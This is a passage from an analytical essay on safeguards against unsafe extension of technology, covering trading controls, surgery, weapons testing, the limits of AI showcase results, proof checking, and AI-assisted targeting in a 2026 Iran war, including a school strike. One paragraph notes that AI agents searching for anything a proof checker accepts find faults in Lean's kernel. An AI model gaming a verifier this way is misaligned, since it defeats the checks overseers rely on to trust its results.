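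The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first action under the rule. The fine was less than 3 per cent of what Knight lost on the day of the failure, so it can have added little to the firm's existing incentive to prevent such losses. Nobody at Knight had imagined this particular failure and nobody outside had tested for it, which explains the missing controls better than greed does.

The rule may also have prevented disasters that the public never heard about, because orders that brokers' controls block rarely make the news. Similar controls limited a mistake in London in May 2022, when a Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Controls that the trader could not override blocked $255 billion of it. He dismissed a pop-up warning about the rest, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before he cancelled the order. Regulators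 fined Citigroup £61.6 million. The pop-up warning, like Knight's 97 unread emails, failed because it relied on a person to act on it.

### Supervised operations

The bile duct injuries that followed keyhole gallbladder surgery led to rules about who could perform it. American hospitals decide which procedures each surgeon may perform, and in 1990 a surgeons' society published guidelines for keyhole work. New York's health department went further in 1992, after reports of at least seven deaths and 185 serious complications in the state in under two years. It told hospitals that surgeons should complete at least 15 supervised keyhole gallbladder removals before operating alone.

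Supervision is sensible because an expert can prevent the worst mistakes while the beginner learns on patients. But 15 supervised operations were probably too few. In Moore and Bennett's study, 90 per cent of the injuries came within a surgeon's first 30 operations, so supervising 15 would cover only about half of that period.

It is also unclear how strictly hospitals applied the rules. Each hospital decided whether to give its surgeons permission, and one that refused would lose patients to one that did not. Injury rates fell during the 1990s, but surgeons were gaining experience everywhere, with or without a strict rule. Comparing New York with neighbouring states might have separated the effect of the rules from that of experience, but there is no well-known study of that kind. The rules took up experienced surgeons' time and caused some delay for patients at hospitals without such surgeons.

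Since about 2010, American surgeons in training have also had to pass a standard test of keyhole surgery knowledge and skills before they can qualify in general surgery. The skills part uses a training box rather than a patient. But when Way and colleagues analysed 252 bile duct injuries in 2003, they attributed 97 per cent to surgeons misreading what they saw and only 3 per cent to poor technical skill. Credentials are better evidence that a surgeon can perform the movements of an operation than that they will recognise unusual anatomy and avoid cutting the wrong duct.

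### An independent tester for weapons

Until 1983 the US armed services largely judged their own weapons. The officers who ran a programme wanted it to succeed, and its testers often belonged to the same service. Members of Congress from both parties complained that tests were too easy and that bad results reached them late or not at all. Over the Pentagon's objections, they created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Operational tests are trials in which ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. A major programme may not move from limited to full production until the director has reported whether its tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

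The Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, was an early case. The Army wanted 618 of them to protect its tanks. The radar had trouble telling helicopters from other objects, and new Soviet helicopters could fire from beyond the gun's range. The new office monitored realistic tests in 1985, and its director advised that the gun did not protect troops well enough. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion.

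The pressure to proceed was strong because the money had been spent and the gun was already in production. Cancelling it spared soldiers a weapon that might have failed them and saved taxpayers the cost of several hundred more. But the Army had to keep relying on older guns and missiles that it had wanted to replace. The office deserves only part of the credit, because the press had ridiculed the gun for years and many in Congress were already reluctant to pay for more.

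The Pentagon's director of operational testing can report on a weapon's tests but has no power to block its deployment. In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the military to field interceptors against long-range missiles by 2004, and it did so before the system had gone through realistic operational tests. The director at the time said there was too little evidence to estimate how well the system would work. Later administrations can also weaken the office. In 2025 the Pentagon cut the office's staff by about half.

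### What the successful brakes have in common

Drug approval and the twin-engine rules come closest to meeting all three conditions. Automatic halts withstood pressure better than either, but the evidence of reduced harm is weaker. These rules and procedures share several features, though each feature has an exception.

The rules that limited unsafe extension usually required the people who wanted to proceed to supply evidence first. This was true of airlines, and of drug companies after 1962. Thalidomide was an exception. In 1960 a drug application was approved automatically unless the FDA objected by a deadline, and thalidomide was held back because Kelsey objected each time the deadline approached. Her determination made up for a badly designed rule, but the FDA had only 11 people to handle all applications, and the next dangerous drug might have gone to a more tired or more obliging reviewer.

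Setting the standard before the pressure arrives also helps. Airlines knew what engine shutdown rate they had to reach, and traders know how large a fall will halt the market. But the market's standard failed on 24 August 2015, even though it was clear, because the index was calculated partly from three-day-old prices. A numerical limit depends on a measurement that keeps working in the conditions the limit is meant for.

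Safeguards tend to hold better when the people who enforce them gain nothing by relaxing them. Kelsey earned no more if Merrell sold more tablets, while hospitals that decided whether their own surgeons were ready stood to lose business if they said no. Stock exchanges are a strong counterexample, because they earn money from trading yet designed and operated the trading halts of March 2020. Their interests may be closer to the public's than they look, because a disorderly crash drives customers away. They had also committed to the halts in advance, in rules that the SEC had approved.

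The twin-engine rules relied heavily on evidence from conditions close to the new ones, such as a year of flying up to 120 minutes from an airport before a move to 180. But the FAA let the Boeing 777 fly up to 180 minutes from an airport as soon as it entered service in 1995. Instead of gaining that experience first, Boeing had to show that it had removed the faults that had caused trouble in earlier aircraft, and to put the whole aircraft through demanding ground and flight tests. The 777 went on to have an excellent record. The FAA approved the 787 in a similar way, but grounded it in January 2013, about 15 months after airlines began flying it, because its batteries had overheated.

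Finally, unsafe extension was limited when institutions kept measuring results after giving permission and could withdraw that permission. The FAA still tracks engine shutdowns around the world, and exchanges changed their price bands when the data showed faults. This safeguard is weaker for products that are hard to remove, such as artificial hips. Registries detected the ASR hip's failures and DePuy withdrew it, but by then tens of thousands of people had the implant, and removing it required another operation.

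## How much does an AI system's success at one task say about another?

AI systems usually reach a new job without the kind of record that airlines had to build up before flying further from an airport, so people judge them by what they have done elsewhere. The headline of Munchau's column, which goes straight from the Riemann proof to the reader's job, is a short version of this argument:

1. The system did X.
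2. X is hard for people.
3. Y is easier for people.
4. So the system can do Y.

The conclusion also assumes, though people rarely say so, that tasks rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for the system as for people. This is usually safe to assume when we judge one another. Anyone who can prove theorems can also count the mugs on a table, because people learn to count first, but machines may acquire skills in a different order.

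The stated premises can fail too. Few would dispute the second in the Riemann case, since *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) calls mathematics "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". The first is more complicated. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge's own timeline of the work runs from 6 October to 16 November. Claude succeeded by working with a professional number theorist and a proof checker, and an institution that buys Claude does not get the other two.

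The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades objecting to a similar argument. From the 1960s, AI researchers treated early successes in chess and simple language tasks as first steps towards human-level intelligence. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He liked his brother Stuart's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and thinks it is on its way to the moon. The monkey does get closer, but climbing will never get it there. On this view, success at one task is progress towards another only if the same method, taken further, also works for the other task.

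The objection identifies a gap in an argument, but the goal may still be within reach. Dreyfus himself wrote dismissively about chess programs in 1965 and lost to one two years later. In a more recent case, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had resolved a fairly well-known problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the Riemann proof came exactly six months later. Skilled forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems by the end of the year. People who expected the May result to lead to bigger proofs were right, but both tasks were in mathematics. Williams leaves open whether the same ability extends much beyond maths and coding, and imagines models that solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan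 a wedding.

### What people infer from one answer

The human generalization function is how people use a system's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured it with an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs for which people would. They collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to tracking players on a football team.

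People's inferences followed a pattern. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that did not, the small model correctly identified which was which 81 per cent of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than a right one.

A better model can do worse if its abilities do not fit this pattern. In an example from the study, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user correctly limits the first model to arithmetic and gets no errors. The same user sees the second model's range and trusts it with all mathematics. If the questions divide equally among the three subjects, a third of its answers are wrong.

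To see whether this happened with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on random pairs of questions:

score = b if the model is right, or α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

Here b is a person's confidence that the model will be right, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. Someone who accepts these weights should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50 per cent when α is 1 and 99 per cent when α is 99. GPT-4, then the most capable of the eight, had the best score at the 50 per cent threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99 per cent (0.379). Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best score at 99 per cent (0.392). Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence and lead them to use the models where they fail.

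The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the 99 per cent threshold, the score nearly equals people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. The figures therefore imply that people would have been about 62 per cent confident in GPT-4 and 61 per cent confident in Alpaca on the questions each got wrong. The researchers also divided each score by the maximum possible with perfect foresight, so GPT-4 got no credit for making fewer mistakes. The safer conclusion is that greater ability did not make mistakes easier to foresee.

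All eight models are now obsolete. In 2025 Vafa and Mullainathan, with Marina Mancoridis and Bec Weeks, tested whether seven newer models could use concepts that they could define. The models gave correct definitions about 94 per cent of the time but often failed to recognise or produce examples of those concepts. The researchers argued that exams work for people because people misunderstand a subject in familiar ways, and examiners know which questions will reveal it. The same exam can mislead when a model's misunderstandings differ from people's.

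### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and AI models find the same things hard. It used short questions that looked easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question was included only if at least one AI model on a test panel got it wrong. People were most accurate on questions about images (84 per cent) and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76 per cent). The 18 current models were least accurate on images (83 per cent) and most accurate on mathematics (98 per cent). Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between people's accuracy and models' was −0.64.

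If that pattern held everywhere, the argument from X to Y would be misleading, because tasks that people find easier would be harder for AI. But the way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions may exaggerate the reversal, because in areas where models rarely fail, the few questions they get wrong may be unusually hard for people too. The result is still strong evidence against assuming that tasks have the same order of difficulty for people and AI.

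The final exam has 136 questions, each in four slightly different versions, for a total of 544. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8 per cent by that standard, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent.

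Some of this drop is arithmetic. If errors were independent, a system that was right 98 per cent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 72 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Asking again would not correct such errors, but an institution could find them by testing the right questions.

The exam shows that a system with a record of spectacular successes can still regularly fail easy questions, and that these failures are hard to predict from how people perform. It doesn't show that people are more reliable. On the original questions in the final set, a single person was right 90.8 per cent of the time, and nobody asked people the same question four times. At that rate, with independent errors, a person would get 16 in a row right about 21 per cent of the time.

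### Why an unreliable prover can produce a reliable proof

The Riemann proof did not depend on Claude being reliable. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code with no comments, and Alpöge admits to not having mastered large parts of the argument. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step against fixed logical rules. Maier explains that if the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter how anyone found the proof. Claude could have produced a thousand wrong proofs first without making the accepted one any less certain.

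The value of such a check is easy to calculate. Let r be the chance that an attempt is right and e the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. If the checker accepts every correct attempt, then

share of accepted answers that are right = r / (r + (1 − r)e)

The less often an AI system is right, the fewer errors its checker can be allowed to miss. If a prover is right once in 1,000 attempts and its checker accepts one in a million wrong proofs, 99.9 per cent of the accepted proofs are right. If the checker is instead a tired human reviewer who misses one error in 20, only 2 per cent of the accepted proofs are right. The same reviewer would be good enough for a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, because 99.7 per cent of its accepted answers would be right.

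The formula optimistically treats e as fixed. A system that searches for anything the checker will accept may find faults in the checker itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding faults in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers published two reports on such faults in August 2026 and have since added four more kernels. Claude wrote one of these, under close human supervision, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Kernels written by other people also accepted this proof, so trust in it doesn't depend on Claude's kernel alone.

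A proof checker also has to be given the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. The two-line version also allows zero, which Lean counts as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ does equal 0³. Other statements are much harder to read. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

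The Riemann proof had an advantage here because experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. The success is therefore excellent evidence that the theorem is true and that Claude, with expert guidance, can sometimes find an extraordinary proof, but it is almost no evidence of how often Claude would be right if nobody could check its work.

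### Which high-stakes tasks have such a check?

Software comes closest to mathematics, because engineers can state rules that a program must obey and prove that it always obeys them. The main obstacle used to be the labor required. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites seL4, a secure operating-system core whose developers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the program. AI has made this work much faster. OpenAI put its own 166-page proof into checkable form in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, based on a rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and a guess that research is 20 times harder.

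Some of this software matters a great deal. Amazon's cloud business has used Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, according to Lean's website. Amazon also runs the real code alongside the Lean version to check whether they agree. But proofs cover only the requirements people have written down. For example, a proof that a drug pump never exceeds the dose a nurse enters does not show that the nurse entered the right dose.

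| Task | What people can check before acting | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Every logical step | Whether the formal statement means what people intend |
| Writing access-control software | Whether the program obeys its stated rules | Whether the rules are the right ones |
| Recommending a cancer treatment | Dose limits, drug interactions, agreement with guidelines | Whether this patient will do better on it |
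| Identifying a person to attack | Whether other intelligence agrees | Who the person is, and whether the other sources share a mistake |

Tasks in the last two rows depend on facts about the world, which no proof can supply. *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (Neuroskeptic, 2026), a neuroscientist's reaction to the news, draws the same contrast between mathematical proof and a career spent working with evidence, experiments and data. Doctors can find out whether a treatment works through a trial, but that takes years and answers the question for an average patient. A strike on the wrong person may never be discovered.

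Institutions often use a human reviewer or a second AI model in place of a formal check. Either can help, but neither is as independent as a kernel. In one group of questions from Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models, from three competing companies, failed the same version, so a second model might well have approved the first one's mistake. As for people, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) report in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that in many domains teams of people and AI have done worse than the better of the two alone.

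### How many tests are enough?

Where nobody can check each answer, an institution has to rely on the system's error rate, and a perfect test record is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a system fails independently with probability p on each case. The chance that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

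If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, the upper limit at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. A system with that rate would pass all 300 tests about 5 per cent of the time, and would make about 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. The true rate may well be much lower, but the institution would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one error in 10,000.

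The same rule helps explain why aviation regulators wanted so much evidence. If an engine type has had no shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, the upper limit on its shutdown rate is 0.012 per 1,000 hours, somewhat below the 0.02 allowed under the 180-minute standard. A showcase success is a single test, which is too few for the approximation to work. Under the exact formula, one success in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent.

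Whether a 1 per cent error rate is acceptable depends on what the system replaces. If people make equally serious mistakes in 5 per cent of cases, refusing the system would cause more harm than using it. But copies of one model, unlike different doctors, tend to make the same mistake, so the model's errors may fall on the same kind of patient.

The limit also applies only to cases like the tested ones. Ilievski and colleagues explain that the main mathematical theories of machine learning assume that new data come from the same source as the old, and that no general guarantee exists when they do not. A hospital that tests a system on adults learns little from this calculation about how the system will perform on children. Also, 300 minor variations on ten patients do not count as 300 independent tests.

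A change in the system can invalidate the limit just as easily. On the mathematics questions in Humanity's First Exam, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was consistently right 97.5 per cent of the time when set to reason at length, but only 55.1 per cent at the low reasoning setting. On vision questions the setting made little difference (69.9 per cent against 66.8). A developer naturally runs a showcase at the most expensive setting, and a customer with 10,000 decisions to make may choose a cheaper one. The showcase results would then be a poor guide to the customer's error rate.

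### The case for general ability

So far the argument has treated each task as separate, which fits modern AI poorly. A general-purpose model can attempt both mathematics and medical questions without anyone rebuilding it, and a model that is better at one is usually better at the other. By contrast, a laser-guided bomb can only follow a laser, so its success is no evidence of any other ability, and Watson needed separate training before it could advise on cancer.

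There is good statistical evidence that an AI system that does well at one task tends to do well at others. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared publicly available language models on a range of standard benchmarks and found that a single underlying dimension accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in their scores. Results on Humanity's First Exam show a similar pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra came first or tied for first in all four broad areas, and the 18 models rank in nearly the same order by their consistent scores in mathematics as in vision, with a correlation of about 0.9.

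This fits with the negative correlation between people and models, because the two figures compare different things. The first compares models with each other, so if one model beats another at mathematics, it will probably also beat it at reading images. The second compares tasks within any one model, and the tasks people find easy are not the ones it does best. A showcase is therefore good evidence for choosing a model but not for deciding which jobs to give it.

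Even for choosing a model, the correlation allows large exceptions. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Hydrogen had the same consistent score in mathematics, 93.3 per cent, but scored 67.9 and 47.9 per cent in vision. Correlations between benchmarks may also overstate how far ability at one task extends to another. Newer models have usually had more training of every kind, so their scores could rise together even if learning mathematics did nothing for vision. Benchmarks also consist mostly of questions with known answers, so they are poor evidence about work where nobody knows the answer.

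Some transfer goes beyond exam questions. For Lean's new kernel, Claude had to write useful software and prove a theorem about it. Williams suggests that the skills behind the Riemann proof resemble those needed to improve AI models, which laboratories can test directly. Williams also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That makes the proof better evidence than a success picked out afterwards, because nobody could choose the test to fit the result.

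We can estimate roughly how much testing a showcase could replace. Suppose a hospital thinks a system's failure rate is either 0.1 or 1 per cent and considers the two equally likely. If the system then passes 300 tests without a failure, the hospital should be about 94 per cent sure of the lower rate. If a showcase had already made it 80 per cent sure, about 150 tests would have been enough to reach the same confidence. The showcase could replace half the testing only because the hospital had some reason to think it was relevant to its own patients, and 80 per cent is a high figure if the showcase was a proof about prime numbers.

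General ability therefore gives institutions good grounds for trying a model in more places, starting with tasks where a person can catch its errors. A hospital impressed by the Riemann proof could let Claude draft discharge letters for doctors to read and correct. If 3,000 varied letters needed no serious correction, the hospital could estimate that Claude makes at most about one serious error per 1,000 letters, but it would have no such estimate for chemotherapy doses.

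## What did the US military do after using AI in the 2026 Iran war?

American forces made unprecedented use of AI to choose bombing targets after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, although nobody can check a choice of target in advance the way Lean checks a proof. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, AI-assisted software for intelligence, planning and targeting built by the data company Palantir. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts this at ten times what was possible before Maven. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days.

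These numbers are as good a showcase as the 1991 film from Baghdad. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has repeated them at conferences. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that he spoke of "magic on the battlefield" at one conference in September.

### Where people decide

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place soon afterwards. Maven now puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on a single map. Image-recognition software labels possible targets, analysts review the labels, and the system suggests which units could attack. A language model (Anthropic's Claude during the war) helps analysts search and interpret the material.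 Pentagon officials say that commanders decide whether to strike and that Maven cannot select or remove a target by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg.

The clearest measure of what Maven adds comes from before the war. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two teams did roughly the same work, so the comparison shows the difference in staff, although an exercise is easier than a war. The totals from Iran are harder to interpret because they also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available and on target lists that people had prepared long before. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes thousands of people who gather intelligence and build such lists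 ahead of possible conflicts, and they deserve some of the credit for the first day.

Critics doubt that human approval means much at this pace. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defence analyst John Arquilla (2026) calculates that at about 500 targets a day, each would get just under three minutes of thought, and he blames the Air Force's obsession with tempo. But his calculation assumes a single reviewer working around the clock. At the 38-day average of about 342 targets a day, one such reviewer would have about four minutes for each target, while fifty sharing the work would have three and a half hours. To judge whether the reviews were rushed, we would need to know how many people reviewed targets and how many targets they had vetted before the war.

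Even a reviewer who has plenty of time may defer to the software, a tendency known as automation bias. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Did the war increase the Pentagon's appetite?

On 9 March, nine days after the war began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it its own budget line and formal long-term standing. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and another system, the Joint Fires Network. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 in September. James Mazol, the official who gave those figures, linked the increase to the war and said people want Maven "once they see the power of it".

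But the number of users was already growing that fast. It reportedly passed 20,000 in May 2025, and Palantir says it had been doubling every six months for more than two years. If that rate had continued,

users = 20,000 × 2^(months since May 2025 ÷ 6)

This gives about 50,000 users for January 2026, matching Mazol's figure, and about 127,000 for September. The reported September figure was "over 100,000", so user numbers alone show no acceleration. The war may still have mattered, since growth that fast has to slow eventually and the fighting could have postponed the slowdown, but we can't tell from three rounded figures.

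Feinberg's order is also weak evidence that the Pentagon changed its mind, because his stated reason was a plan to link sensors and commanders across the armed services, which the Pentagon had been pursuing since 2019. The maximum value of Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion in May 2025. On 9 January, seven weeks before the war, the Pentagon had issued an "AI-first" strategy, which the law firm Holland & Knight summarises for contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

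Before the bombing of Iran began, the January strategy had shifted the burden of proof to officials who doubted AI. It gives an office that refuses to share data seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose resources. Suppliers should be able to deliver the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for independent tests.

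The war did make people use Maven more heavily. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that use rose month over month by 89 per cent on classified networks and 38 per cent on unclassified ones. By comparison, use that doubles every six months grows by only 12 per cent a month. Peak daily use of language models rose about 45-fold, to some 20 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that these models read and write). That equals the daily use of 80,000 heavy civilian users, based on Breaking Defense's figure of up to 250,000 tokens each.

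The showcase doesn't explain all of this surge, because a military uses its targeting software more when it is at war. The surge is good evidence that the military relied on Maven for the task it was built for, but evidence that the military extended its use of AI has to come from other tasks.

### Where Maven went next

Most of the new tasks have lower stakes than bombing. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that the Pentagon is extending Maven to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting. The Pentagon is also exploring trials of AI for contracts and legal advice, with people still involved. A badly drafted contract can waste a lot of money, but someone can usually amend it.

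The war showed that planners needed a better picture of which munitions they would have over the next 90 days, and some of this extension was a response to that need. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon was very good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting them to its supply chains, and that it had underestimated how long wars last. The military would therefore have had reason to buy logistics software even if Maven had not impressed anyone.

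The Pentagon's trial of AI to speed up software authorisation deserves more caution than the other trials. Officials must authorise software before it can run on military networks, partly for security reasons, and the full process from a call for proposals to authorisation can take 18 months. If the AI misses a flaw in another AI system, it weakens one of the checks on that system, and the flaw could affect everything the system does.

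Targeting software has also reached American partners. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, US Central Command reportedly used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen, and has announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates. The task is the same, but the stakes could be higher if American officers have less say in what the partner attacks.

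The government also defended a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company in a federal lawsuit, on the grounds that the military had used the company's AI, Grok, for strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*). Grok's role in the strikes has no bearing on how the data centre affects its neighbours.

The largest new institution is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for the nomination of a commander by 7 January and initial operations by October 2027. Congress must pass a law to create such a command, but the memo says Hegseth could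 delegate existing powers if it doesn't. The command is mainly about cheap drones, so Maven's record in Iran is at most an indirect cause. Hegseth named the project after a much older showcase, the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army, although Vincent notes that France went on to win the war.

### Targets struck and war aims

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. He credits AI with cutting work that took hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command is more specific, saying AI cut the time for threat intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This is one of the better arguments for the technology because it compares the same task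 before and after AI, and the people it protects are easy to identify.

Reports from later in the year make the war itself look much less successful. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, concluded in June that President Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, found in late November that Iran was still attacking American forces and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. An air strike had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and his son had succeeded him. Hitting targets faster had used up the military's target list sooner but had not ended the war. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the military had mostly run out of designated targets.

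Cooper and the critics disagree partly because he is judging the damage to Iran's forces and they are judging whether the war brought a political victory. But Iran's continued attacks outside its borders are evidence against even his narrower claim.

None of this shows that Maven worked badly. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what people had programmed them to do, and there is good evidence that Maven quickly finds and processes targets, as its developers intended. But its speed was almost no evidence of whether more strikes would make Iran's government give in, which was a question for politicians and generals. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argued that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

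### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were there and that at least 165 people died. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) put the dead at 168 or more, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Breaking Defense gives at least 175. More recent counts are lower. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). As of late September, the US military had not officially accepted responsibility, though Cooper had testified that the incident "correlated"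 with an American attack.

The school building was once inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall went up between the school and the compound sometime from 2013 to 2016, but American databases reportedly still listed the school as a military site. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image, taken three months before the strike, that shows the walled-off school with people in front of it. The school also had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

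AI's part in the error is disputed. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. Völkerrechtsblog's *lessons learned from the minab school strike* describes internal American findings that attribute the strike to outdated data, not the technology. But Klare reports a preliminary assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision.

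These accounts are mostly compatible. People failed to update a database, Maven may have passed the error on, and somebody approved the strike. The important disagreement is over whether the school would have been hit without Maven. It might have been, since analysts made similar mistakes before AI, as in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But a slower process might have given someone time to look at a recent photograph.

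Speed can cause more errors even if each decision is as careful as before. Suppose one in 1,000 entries on a target list is dangerously out of date, and reviewers catch nine out of ten of these. A campaign against 1,300 targets would include 0.13 wrongful strikes on average, while a campaign against 13,000 would include 1.3. Reviewers would have to miss only one bad entry in 100, instead of one in ten, to keep the larger campaign's average at 0.13. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing work can speed up that kind of error.

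Semafor's sources think AI would have been unlikely to miss the school, because it can take in far more imagery and public information than analysts can. That is a sensible reason to add an AI check, but it does little to defend the system as it stood in February, when the military was already using AI and still did not catch the error.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes so that the software can re-examine old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts distinguish civilian buildings from military ones. They also brought in more public information, which should help because a school's website, for example, is independent of the military's database and so is unlikely to repeat its mistakes. But Maven still cannot correct the database, and the public has no figures on how many errors the new checks catch or miss.

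The official inquiry, which began in March, could settle some of these questions. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections. As of 26 November, officials had still not published them.

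### What happened to the brakes

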